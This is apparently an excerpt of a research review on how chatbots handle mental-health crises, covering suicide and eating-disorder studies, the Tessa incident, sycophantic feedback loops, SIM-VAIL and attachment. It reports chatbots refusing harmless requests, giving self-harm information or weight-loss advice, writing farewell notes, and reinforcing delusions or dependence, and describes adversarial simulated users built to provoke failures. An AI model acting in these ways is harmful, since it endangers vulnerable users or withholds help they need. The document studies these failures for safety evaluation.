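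Direct answers are sometimes appropriate. ChatGPT answered some dangerous questions too openly but often declined low-risk requests for help, including one for online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. It also gave an outdated hotline number instead of 988. Gemini avoided answering most high-risk questions, but it also refused to give most of the harmless statistics.

The researchers ran the test in October 2024 through cloud services, using GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*. The models refused every very-high-risk question in that test, but Live Science's *'Extremely alarming': ChatGPT and Gemini respond to high-risk questions about suicide* reports that ChatGPT and Gemini answered some such questions when journalists ran their own tests. The company Mpathic more recently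 evaluated six major models and found that they mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled with subtle signs of risk, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

Many people in distress don't ask a question. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al., 2026), published in *JMIR Mental Health*, tested how five models responded to just over 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets. Each model received each message three times, without any earlier conversation. GPT-4o mini labelled each message as one of six types of crisis or as no crisis. It then scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria from a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience of mental illness.

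Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies 2.79% of the time, while the other four models ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 0.80% for Llama 4 Scout. These averages are low partly because about 60% of the messages showed no crisis. For messages about self-harm, the rate was 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast, 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout, 2.9% for GPT-4o mini, 1.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 and at most 1.2% for GPT-5 nano.

All five models had trouble with indirect messages, in which someone asked for dangerous information without saying why. Some of the worst replies, especially from Grok, gave the information after a brief warning. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, often apologised, said it could not help and suggested a professional. Largely because of such replies, about 27% of its responses to suicidal messages scored in the middle of the scale. They gave no dangerous information but might discourage someone from asking for help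 again.

GPT-4o mini was both the grader and one of the models tested. Its scores were within one point of a human expert's in 84% of cases, while two human experts' scores were that close to each other in 95% of cases, so large gaps between models are more reliable than small ones.

### Unequal protection across conditions

Companies have focused much of their safety work on suicide and self-harm. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes a 2026 study by Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca that tested whether this protection extends to other conditions. The researchers tried to get past the safeguards of eight chatbots in hundreds of conversations about 16 conditions. Most chatbots' safeguards held up for suicide and self-harm but were much weaker for eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and other conditions.

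The latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek each had an 81% failure rate on sensitive mental health questions. Claude was the safest overall, and Grok did as well as Claude Sonnet. The testers were trying to defeat the safeguards, so 81% is not the chance that an ordinary question gets a harmful answer. The differences between conditions are more informative than the overall rate. Some models were more guarded about gambling or insomnia than about eating disorders or bipolar disorder, which Canca considers much more dangerous.

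Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found almost the reverse. The models they tested did worst on self-harm and suicidal thoughts, and substance use was one of their best categories. The two studies probably measured different abilities. A chatbot can respond well to someone who describes drug withdrawal and still give out drug information under pressure. A stock refusal would also pass a test of safeguards, but it scored poorly with graders who wanted support. The two studies' results for Grok also differ, which suggests that neither ranking of companies would hold for every version and task.

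Two other studies found the same weak protection for eating disorders. In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) combined user descriptions with requests about food to make 11,712 prompts and gave them to three small open models from 2024. A clinician on the team reviewed 268 replies and judged 44.7% safe. Even when nothing in the prompt suggested risk, the clinician judged about 30% of the advice from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B unsafe, compared with 4% from Qwen 2.5 7B. Each of these per-model percentages is based on only about 23 replies.

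The clinician rated every outright refusal safe, so the ratings don't capture any harm that refusals cause. When users disclosed an eating disorder and then made an ordinary request, such as asking whether they could eat a common food, Gemma refused 94% of the time. A refusal may help if it directs the person to a specialist organisation, but without that referral, someone already afraid of eating may take it as confirmation that the food is dangerous.

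Wang and colleagues tested three newer models, Gemma 4, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, on 97 questions from an online eating disorder forum. They presented the questions both alone and with short descriptions of the user. High-risk replies were about twice as common when the models received only the question, even though many questions contained terms that people with eating disorders use among themselves. An explicit mention of an eating disorder raised the average safety score by 10 to 14 points out of 100.

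Replies to the same question were also safer for users with a low body mass index than for those with a high one, by about 15 points for Gemma and GLM and 25 for Qwen. They were slightly safer for women than for men, and for white users than for Black or Asian users. This pattern fits the stereotype that eating disorders affect thin, white women, and it leaves heavier people with the same illness less protected.

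Mentioning an eating disorder made the replies safer in every respect except that the models became worse at challenging narrow views of who has eating disorders. A Claude model graded the replies. A clinician who checked a sample found that the grader had underestimated the risk more often than it had overestimated it, so the true safety scores may be somewhat lower.

### The case of Tessa

Experts can check a tool's content in advance, but the history of Tessa, an American chatbot, shows how that protection can fail. Researchers built it to deliver Body Positive, a course of eight short conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) reports that the course was for women aged 18 to 30 at risk of an eating disorder, and that the planned trial excluded women who already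 appeared to have one. Tessa went beyond answering questions by asking users to reflect on their body image, but it taught general skills from prewritten text and did not treat a disorder.

The original course reduced concerns about weight and shape among its intended users, at-risk women, according to *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health*.

Even so, the scripted version made mistakes. Chan and colleagues reviewed transcripts from 2,409 users and found that Tessa's automatic praise sometimes rewarded harmful remarks. When Tessa asked one user to list things they liked about themselves, the user wrote only self-criticism. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Experts had approved that reply, but they could not check it against everything a user might say before it. The researchers replaced much of the praise with neutral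 wording and later found only minor errors.

In 2022, Cass, the company that operated Tessa, added a generative AI question-and-answer feature, which allowed Tessa to write replies that its designers had never seen. WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Cass's chief executive said the change was part of the company's contract with the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), the non-profit that had funded Tessa and offered it to the public. NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would not have approved it.

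In spring 2023, NEDA announced that it was closing its helpline after more than 20 years and promoted Tessa as a prevention resource. A spokesperson described Tessa to the news site Motherboard as rule-based, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, but that description was already out of date.

In late May, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa then gave her weight-loss advice, including a weekly target and calorie limits. She gave NEDA screenshots of the conversation, and NEDA withdrew the chatbot within 24 hours, on 30 May. Maxwell was trying out the tool, so her conversation is evidence of harmful output but not of observed harm to a user.

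The generative feature may not explain every failure. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorders organisation had complained that Tessa was sorting snacks into healthy and unhealthy ones. Cass said this text was scripted, but Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who led Tessa's design, denied that her team wrote it. An earlier expert review offers little assurance if neither the operator nor the designers can say where a sentence came from.

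In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue that Tessa was never truly rule-based, because it used AI to detect the tone of users' messages. They cite the misplaced praise as evidence, but a fixed script would make the same mistake, and Chan and colleagues used tone detection to help correct it. Sharp and colleagues make a stronger point when they warn that test results for one version of a chatbot may not apply after an upgrade. The trial of Body Positive could not show that the 2023 version of Tessa was safe, particularly for people with eating disorders, whom the trial excluded.

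### The same question from two people

Suppose a pharmacy student asks a chatbot for the maximum safe daily dose of a common painkiller. A good reply gives the limit on the packet and explains that some illnesses and other medicines can lower the safe dose. This information is public, and knowing it helps people avoid accidental overdoses.

If someone writes that they see no reason to go on and then asks the same question, the limit is still accurate, but the person needs a different reply. The chatbot should respond to the despair first, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, give a crisis line and encourage the person to contact someone who can stay with them. Stating only the limit would ignore the danger, and a flat refusal could end the conversation when the person most needs help.

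The same chatbot is an information-only tool for a student but not for someone who needs personal support. A company can label its product "for information only", but people can still type anything into it.

Safety then depends on how the model uses the information it receives. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a disclosure often improves the reply. However, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models sometimes gave neutral, factual answers even to messages they could label as a crisis when asked to classify them.

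The case is harder if the person in despair opens a new chat and types only the question about the painkiller. The message is then identical to the student's, so no system that sees only the text can tell the two people apart. Suppose 20 of every 10,000 people who ask this question are thinking about suicide. If the chatbot refuses everyone, it withholds safety information from 9,980 people to keep it from 20 who can read it on the packet. But giving everyone only that information does nothing to help the 20.

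A better default is to give everyone the limit and a crisis line, and to tell them to seek urgent medical help if they have exceeded the limit, even if they feel well. This adds a few seconds of reading for the student. When the information would mainly be used for self-harm, a chatbot should withhold it and still offer help.

A developer could guarantee information-only use by removing free text and offering a fixed menu of articles that experts have checked. Such a tool could not generate its own diet advice or begin counselling users unless someone later added those abilities, as Cass did with Tessa. But it could not detect that a reader was in despair, so every page would need to show how to reach a person who could help.

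## Harm that builds over a conversation in emotionally engaged systems

A chatbot that someone confides in every evening can harm them without ever giving a dangerous answer. A clinician who read any single reply might find it kind and reasonable. The harm comes from repetition, for example when the chatbot sympathises with the same fear thirty times and never questions it. Most tests of information-only tools score one answer at a time, so they cannot detect this kind of harm.

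Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that advises families on technology, warned that a chatbot's empathetic tone may feel helpful to teenagers while delaying real intervention. It also criticised chatbots for ending replies with follow-up questions that keep the conversation going, and for using chat history in a way that imitates a relationship with a therapist.

### The feedback loop

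*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that a person and a chatbot can fall into a similar pattern. They do not claim that the chatbot believes anything, only that it can write as though it did. The loop has four steps:

1. The user expresses a belief, such as a suspicion that colleagues left them out of lunch on purpose.
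2. The chatbot agrees, or at least treats the suspicion as reasonable. This is the sycophancy that training on human ratings can encourage.
3. The user's belief becomes firmer. The reply looks like confirmation from a well-informed outsider, and people give extra weight to information that fits their existing views.
4. The chatbot adapts. The user's next message is more certain, and it joins the text from which the model produces its next reply.

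By the fourth step, the conversation contains more suspicion, so a reply that fits it is likely to contain more too. This happens even though the model has not been retrained. If the chatbot stores notes about the user, the suspicion can also carry over into later chats.

A friend could reinforce a false belief in the same way, but a friend has other sources of information and may eventually disagree or lose patience. Chatbots tend to give way too easily when a user objects. If objecting doesn't work, the user can start a new chat or tell the chatbot to behave differently. Chatbots also sound equally fluent and confident whether they are right or wrong, so users lose one of the cues people rely on to judge how far to trust a speaker.

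Dohnány and colleagues expect the loop to be strongest in people who are already ill or isolated. People with psychosis, for instance, often reach confident conclusions from very little evidence. Someone who rarely sees other people has fewer chances to hear a different view, and emotional dependence on the chatbot can reduce those chances further.

Two of the paper's authors have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at British clinics. But such cases cannot show whether the chatbot caused the illness, worsened it or merely became part of it. The authors describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative and say that nobody knows how common the loop is.

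### A simulation of the loop

To test whether the loop could occur, Dohnány and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini talk to each other. One played a user with some degree of paranoia, who opened by asking whether the team had deliberately left them out of lunch. The other played the chatbot and was told to use one of six styles, ranging from reinforcing paranoia to asking open questions. The researchers ran ten conversations of ten turns each for every pairing of user and style, 300 conversations in all. A third copy of the model then rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

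The researchers tested whether the paranoia in one message predicted the paranoia in the next. Their statistical model accounted for the pairing, the point in the conversation and how paranoid each speaker had already been. The user and chatbot influenced each other. When a user's message was one unit more paranoid, the chatbot's next reply was 0.450 units more paranoid on average. When the chatbot's reply was one unit more paranoid, the user's next message was 0.374 units more paranoid.

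Multiplying the two figures gives the effect of one full circuit from user to chatbot and back. Each extra unit of paranoia the user expresses adds about 0.17 units (0.450 × 0.374) through the chatbot's reply, on top of what the user carries over from before. One circuit therefore changes little, and a large shift takes either many circuits or a user who retains each small increase. The same calculation applies to decreases, so a calmer reply should lead to a slightly calmer user.

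The simulation shows that the loop is possible, but not how often real users enter it. The researchers told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia, an instruction ordinary chatbots don't have. A language model playing a suspicious person may be easier or harder to sway than a real one. Since the same model played both speakers and rated their messages, any quirk it has could affect all three roles.

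### Reassurance, one reply at a time

A loop can form even when the chatbot never agrees with the user's fear. Suppose Dana sends her manager a short email and then worries that it sounded rude. She pastes it into a chatbot and asks for an opinion. The chatbot correctly tells her the email is clear and polite. This is useful, and most people would stop asking at that point.

Then the manager replies, "Noted". Dana asks whether he is annoyed. The chatbot answers that busy people often write short replies and that nothing here suggests annoyance. This is still sensible, although the chatbot cannot know what the manager feels.

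Ten minutes later, Dana asks the chatbot whether it is sure, because her manager normally writes "thanks". It says that her worry is understandable and repeats that he is probably fine. She briefly feels better again, then wonders whether to apologise just in case. The chatbot praises her thoughtfulness and drafts an apology, so she is now acting as if she had offended him. The manager asks what she is sorry for, and Dana returns to ask the chatbot whether she has made things worse.

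The chatbot's replies supported her habit of settling each doubt by asking, even though each one disputed her fear and none was unkind or clearly false. Every answer brought relief, which made her more likely to ask again, and she never found out that the worry would have faded by itself. In obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), where intrusive doubts can lead to constant checking, this pattern helps keep the illness going.

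The third question was probably the best point to change course. The chatbot could have acknowledged the worry, pointed out that it had already answered twice, and suggested that Dana leave the email alone until tomorrow. The same reply to her first question would have been strange and unhelpful. The right reply depends on how often she has asked. Someone who rated the third exchange without seeing the earlier ones would probably prefer the reassuring answer.

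### How SIM-VAIL tests for loops

Researchers have to test whole conversations to detect such patterns. Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) note in *Lost in Delusion* that earlier work mostly examined general therapeutic quality or whether a model could spot a crisis in a single message. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a test called SIM-VAIL to fill this gap, which they describe in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop", a conversation in which apparently supportive replies strengthen the psychological process behind a user's condition.

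Three psychiatrists wrote 30 profiles for simulated users, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intents (what the user wants from the chatbot). The researchers ran each profile three times on each of nine chatbots, which produced 810 conversations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure without directly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. Each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had succeeded, or after ten turns. The median length was eight turns. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored each conversation as a whole, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each exchange separately.

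The scores covered 13 dimensions of mental health risk, each rated from 1 to 10. The dimensions included reinforcing harmful beliefs, supporting risky actions, encouraging dependence, playing down symptoms and responding badly to self-harm. The main results use a general dimension, "concerning behaviour", on which 1 means no concern and 10 means clearly harmful.

| | Profile | How the simulated user behaved | Concern about the chatbots' replies |
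|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Psychosis | Saw threats or hidden meaning in neutral events | High |
| Vulnerability | Mania | Felt supremely confident, slept little and acted on impulse | High |
| Vulnerability | Depression | Felt worthless and hopeless, and withdrew from others | Medium |
| Vulnerability | Insecure attachment | Feared abandonment and kept testing the bond | Medium |
| Vulnerability | OCD | Had intrusive thoughts and could not tolerate doubt | Low |
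| Intent | Glorification | Presented suffering or an extreme state as admirable | High |
| Intent | Dependence | Sought an exclusive closeness with the chatbot | High |
| Intent | Risky action | Wanted permission for, or help with, a dangerous step | High |
| Intent | Belief validation | Wanted the chatbot to confirm an interpretation | Medium |
| Intent | Minimisation | Wanted to hear that symptoms were nothing serious | Medium |
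| Intent | Reassurance | Wanted quick relief from fear or doubt | Low |

### Which users and turns raised the scores

The chatbots' replies depended on the combination of a user's vulnerability and intent, as well as on each one separately. The chatbots generally replied safely to users with OCD, but less so when those users wanted to depend on the chatbot or take a risk. When depressed users presented their suffering as admirable, the chatbots became more likely to give replies that enabled self-harm. As a control, the researchers also simulated healthy adults with the same six intents, and the chatbots' replies to them were significantly less concerning.

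Dana's case, which combines doubt and reassurance seeking, resembles the profiles with the lowest scores. Those scores may be low because chatbots handle such cases well, or because the judge rated reassurance as less harmful than an OCD specialist would.

The type of harm varied too. With mania and psychosis, it was more often overt, such as endorsing harm to other people. With depression, OCD and insecure attachment, it more often involved dependence, avoidance or repeated reassurance. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that reducing one type could increase the other. For example, making a chatbot more empathetic so that it handles dangerous plans better may also lead users to rely on it more.

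Concern rose as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis, and earliest when users sought dependence or glorification. The researchers sorted the conversations into four patterns: risk stayed low throughout, climbed gradually, appeared soon after the first turn and remained high, or rose and then fell.

The design of the test may explain part of this rise. The simulated users were trying to provoke a failure and stopped when they thought they had one, so conversations would tend to end on a bad reply. To check this, the researchers extended 766 conversations to the full ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by only 0.23 points, and 83.5% of the conversations kept the same pattern. This makes early stopping an unlikely explanation, but the users may also have applied more pressure as the conversation went on. A chatbot may do worse at turn eight because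 the conversation has changed its behaviour, or because the eighth message is harder to handle than the first.

### Differences between chatbots

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, Grok 3 and 4, and Llama 3.1 70B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for concerning behaviour, at 1.02, close to the minimum possible. GPT-5 came next at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest score. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for the Grok models.

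Claude Sonnet 4.5 was safe across the user profiles, while the two Grok models and Llama were concerning across most of them. GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the Gemini models varied more with the user. An average score is a poor guide to the safety of these models, because a chatbot that responds well to someone with OCD may still encourage someone in a manic episode.

Claude's lead deserves some scrutiny because Claude models also played the users and judged the replies. When the researchers retested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles, Sonnet's score rose to 1.9. That is still below GPT-5's 3.02, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because GPT-5's comes from the test run by Claude. In a separate check, models rated their own replies about 0.9 points more leniently than other models did. Sonnet 4.5, which scored the individual exchanges, was one of the nine chatbots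 tested, though the main judge, Opus 4.5, was not. Claude's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### The effect of changing one reply

If a loop drives the harm, interrupting it early should improve what follows. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this on about 500 conversations, starting from the first reply in each that scored 7 or more. They first rewrote the user message just before that reply more calmly and had the chatbot answer again. The new reply was much less concerning, which shows that the chatbots' replies depended strongly on the user's latest message.

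The researchers then replaced the concerning reply with a safer one, leaving the user's message unchanged. The conversation continued alongside a copy that kept the original reply. The chatbot's next reply was safer in the altered version. The difference averaged about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale and lasted through all five replies they followed, with no clear sign of fading.

This is better evidence for a loop than the rise in scores over time, because the two versions were identical up to the altered reply. One good reply helped only slightly, however. It did not undo the rest of the conversation, and the simulated user was still trying to provoke a failure. Weilnhammer and colleagues suggest that a classifier could detect early escalation and revise a risky reply before the user sees it. The classifier would have to assess the whole conversation, since risky replies often look harmless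 in isolation.

### How far to trust SIM-VAIL

To check the automated scores, 27 doctors in Britain and the United States rated 375 exchanges from the test. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.49 with the automated scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between two doctors' ratings of the same exchanges was 0.41. The automated scores therefore matched a doctor's ratings at least as closely as a second doctor's did, but the doctors did not agree very closely with one another.

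Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist. The doctors also saw one exchange at a time, so their ratings cannot confirm that harm built up over a conversation. Weilnhammer, a psychiatrist, scored 270 whole conversations and agreed more closely with the judge, at 0.73 on a measure of absolute agreement. But Weilnhammer helped design the test and write the user profiles. Ratings of complete conversations by an independent group of psychiatrists would provide stronger support.

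The simulated users seem fairly realistic. Doctors rated 80% of their messages as broadly plausible or genuine and only 1% as clearly artificial. The users' goals were less typical, because few people set out to make a chatbot fail. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe their results as a "risk floor", partly because 30 profiles cannot represent every kind of patient. But hostile testing usually finds failures more often than ordinary use would, so the results are better evidence of where chatbots are weak than of how often they fail in ordinary use.

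The researchers accessed the chatbots through an application programming interface (API), the connection software developers use. The consumer apps may add instructions, filters and memory of past chats, which could make replies safer or riskier. All nine models now have successors.

Several of the authors have commercial ties. Matthew Nour, who helped lead both SIM-VAIL and the paper on *folie à deux*, works for Microsoft AI and owns Microsoft stock. Weilnhammer is a paid consultant to Microsoft AI, which also funded the doctors' ratings. Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, was not among the nine the team tested. None of this shows that the results are biased, and the team has published its transcripts and code so others can check them.

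### Newer models: help and harm in one reply

Transluce's August 2026 evaluation included much newer models. It used 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them written as difficult edge cases. Automated judges looked for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the rest are more exploratory.

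Recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support more often than earlier ones did. They also reinforced delusions and mania less often. The newest did so in roughly 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. This supports SIM-VAIL's finding that newer versions tend to be safer, although a rate of 36% is still high.

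Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Some recent models continued a story about suicide even when details suggested the user was writing about themselves, and a few helped write farewell notes to relatives. Axios' *Study* reports that helpful and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply. A chatbot might urge the user to seek support and then write the farewell note anyway. Older models were more likely to provide the harmful material without expressing concern.

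The change is an improvement because the user at least sees where to get help, but it also makes replies harder to score. This reply would pass a test that checks for a helpline number and fail one that checks for harmful assistance. Someone who wants the note finished could ignore the helpline and copy the text.

Refusing all fiction about suicide would be a crude solution, because novelists write about it and some people use stories to deal with a loss or with feelings they have survived. Signs that a story is about its author may appear gradually. For example, a character might be given the user's job, and later have children with the same names as the user's. To notice this, a chatbot has to connect details from across the conversation instead of considering only the latest request.

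Transluce also compared API test results with the behavior of consumer chatbot apps, using access provided by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It found that the apps were not generally safer than the API tests suggested, apart from showing banners with crisis resources. It could not make this comparison for older models such as GPT-4o, which were no longer available in the apps.

OpenAI and Anthropic also gave Transluce anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which Transluce used to make the simulated users more realistic. This improved the test but made an independent evaluator partly reliant on the companies it was evaluating. Transluce has published its agreement template, transcripts and scores.

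### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

A chatbot can avoid harmful content and still do too little for someone in danger. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Scale AI, measured what 25 models did for users in 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation had its own checklist, which a model drafted and a clinician revised, with items weighted by importance.

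A reply's score is the weight of the checklist items it satisfies divided by the total weight of all items. If three items are worth 20, 10 and 10 points, a reply that satisfies the first two scores 30 out of 40, or 75%. The best model averaged 88.4% and the median model 71.4%. Replies that clinicians had written or edited reached 98.7%, although the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the checklist.

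The median model satisfied 94.5% of the weighted items on avoiding harmful content and 98.2% of those on not moralising. It did worse on items that required an active step, satisfying 70.3% of those on directing users to practical help and 46.0% of those on calming the situation. Scores barely changed with urgency, from 70.0% when a user was planning self-harm to 71.9% when the user was already acting.

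Rein and colleagues then looked only at conversations in which a model had met every item for recognising the crisis. In 35.3% of them, the model missed at least one item about connecting the user with help. This rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

This research is probably the basis for a TIME article that month, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), which reported that chatbots spot distress well but frequently fail to refer users to resources. However, the 35.3% figure can include responses that missed one item but still offered help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these incomplete responses and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help and 77% named a crisis line or emergency service. If the sample is typical, models offered no route to human help in about 2% of the crises they recognised (5.5% of 35.3%).

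The scoring rule accounts for some of the rest. Judges scored only the last reply in each conversation, and in 21% of the longer cases in the sample, the chatbot had mentioned a source of help earlier but left it out of that reply. Scoring the last reply makes sense if users act on what they read most recently, but a counsellor who gave someone a phone number five minutes ago would not necessarily keep repeating it.

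Models may also have different standards from the clinicians. The researchers showed 22 of the models a reply that had failed an item next to one that satisfied it, and asked which was the better message to send. For items that made up 85% of the missed weight, the model could identify the reply that satisfied the item once it saw the item, but did not otherwise prefer that reply. So the models usually seem able to recognise what the clinicians wanted. The study does not show whether those replies would help users more.

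A filter can also leave users without a reply. One model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations. The rate was 34.2% in conversations where the user's distress was escalating, but only 0.8% in those about planning suicide.

### Whether safeguards weaken in long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that trained safeguards could weaken in very long conversations, and there are plausible reasons why. Each new message adds to the text that shapes the next reply, while the developer's instructions stay the same length. After weeks of affectionate or despairing messages, a reply that matches their tone may become more likely than one that follows the original training. Dohnány and colleagues add that safety tests usually involve short conversations, while some real ones last for days. Developers may therefore never have seen how a model behaves in conversations that long and personal.

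Direct evidence for this explanation is limited. Rein and colleagues found an average score of 74.2% in conversations with one user message and 68.5% in those with several, nearly always three. But the longer conversations may have scored lower simply because they were harder. The researchers also asked clinicians to label the safety of each reply within a conversation, to see where replies became unsafe. The clinicians' agreement was close to chance, and the researchers withdrew the analysis.

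The same team separately collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite fail. Eighteen contained at least one violation. Sycophancy was the most common, in 15 conversations, and emotional dependence and reinforcement of psychosis each appeared in ten. This suggests that a determined person can usually get a bad reply from this model within about 40 exchanges. Because the labels apply to whole conversations, the results don't show whether later replies are less safe than earlier ones.

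Fifty licensed clinicians designed the 300 role plays in Mpathic's suicide test, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios reports that models still struggled when risk unfolded over a long conversation. Length and subtlety went together here too, since a risk that emerges slowly is also harder to see at any one point.

Data from real users also make it hard to tell whether long conversations cause distress or distressed people talk for longer. 404 Media reports that, with some models, users in longer sessions are more likely to show signs of a mental health crisis, but either explanation could account for this. A cleaner experiment would place the same worrying message after 2, 20 and 200 exchanges, and vary whether those exchanges were neutral or emotional. If replies got worse only after emotional exchanges, the feedback loop would be the likelier cause. If they also got worse after neutral ones,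 length itself would be the problem.

Long conversations with chatbots are also at issue in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, confirmed his suicidal thoughts and helped him write a suicide note (Techzine, 2025). OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, but acknowledged that the case is serious and said that GPT-5 handles mental health crises better. The suit is one of several against OpenAI, Google and other companies over suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Florida has also sued OpenAI.

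Transluce's findings on GPT-4o cannot establish what happened to Adam Raine. Transluce tested the model with simulated users through the API, without the safeguards and settings the app had at the time. To judge the parents' claim, a court would need the full record of the conversations, in order, and evidence about the rest of Adam's life.

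## Why emotional attachment raises risk

Someone who confides in a chatbot for months may become attached to it, which could make the failures described above more dangerous. In SIM-VAIL, for instance, chatbots gave some of their most worrying replies to simulated users who wanted an exclusive bond. But people become attached to many harmless things, and therapists deliberately build a bond with their patients, so whether attachment to a chatbot adds risk depends on what it consists of and what it leads to.

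### Engagement, attachment, dependence and alliance

Emotional attachment is a felt bond with a chatbot, whereas engagement is how much someone uses it. A translator who uses a chatbot six hours a day but would readily switch to a cheaper rival is engaged but not attached. A widower who talks to one for ten minutes before bed and would be heartbroken if it vanished is attached, though he uses it far less. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* makes a similar distinction between frequent use, which may be productive study, and dependence on a chatbot's reassurance, which may reflect insecurity.

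Attachment becomes emotional dependence when the user struggles to cut down or when the chatbot displaces other support. Suppose Priya feels close to her chatbot and tells it about her day, but also sleeps well, sees friends twice a week and forgets to open the app on holiday. She is attached but shows no sign of dependence. If she started talking to it until three in the morning, tried and failed to stop, and cancelled dinners to stay home with it, she would be dependent, even if she felt no fonder of it than before.

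Therapeutic alliance combines a bond with agreement on the goals and tasks of therapy. Priya has the bond but no agreed goals or tasks. A patient with panic attacks has all three if she trusts a supervised chatbot and agrees to its plan for her to ride the bus one stop further each week. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) argues that ordinary chatbot conversations are not a therapeutic alliance, because they lack shared goals, informed consent and professional accountability.

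A patient can form a therapeutic alliance with a chatbot and still become dependent on it. For example, she might reach her goal of riding the bus alone but be unable to get through an evening without messaging the chatbot.

Researchers draw the line between attachment and dependence in different places. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) treats sadness at the end of a conversation as a sign of attachment, while *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts distress at separation towards dependence. A finding about "dependence" in one paper may therefore describe what another calls attachment. OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment among ChatGPT users also doesn't show how many of them are dependent.

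### The argument in five premises

The argument that attachment raises risk has five premises:

1. Warmth and memory in a chatbot invite attachment.
2. Attachment raises trust and disclosure.
3. Trust makes a user more likely to act on a bad reply.
4. Reliance on the chatbot displaces people who would notice danger.
5. A change, refusal or shutdown hurts an attached user more.

Emotional attachment could raise risk even for users who don't trust the chatbot much or have never followed its advice. A shutdown could still hurt them, and drifting away from friends could put them in more danger.

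### Warmth invites attachment, but memory may not

Kirk and colleagues tested the effect of warmth by using a steering vector, a mathematical adjustment to a model's internal activity, to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behavior in Llama 3.1 70B. The model's replies included jokes, simulated emotion and expressions of interest in the user at the warm end of the scale (+1), and were formal and distant at the cold end (−1).

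For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version of an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned how warm the model was, whether the conversations were personal or political, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats.

On a 100-point scale, people who talked to the warm versions reported feeling about 6 points sadder when conversations ended and about 10 points better understood. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth, around +0.5, while the warmest version put some people off. The researchers also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as a setting of +0.28, and models had become warmer each year.

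Participants found the warm versions less engaging over the weeks, but their sadness at parting grew. About 23% of all participants wanted their chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers consider a possible sign of dependence. Personal conversations with a warm model produced one more case of this pattern for every 11 people than political conversations with a cold model.

Memory had little effect on attachment, although participants clearly noticed it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which people felt increasingly understood over three weeks even though the chatbot forgot every conversation. A few weeks may be too short to judge, since a companion used for years has far more to remember.

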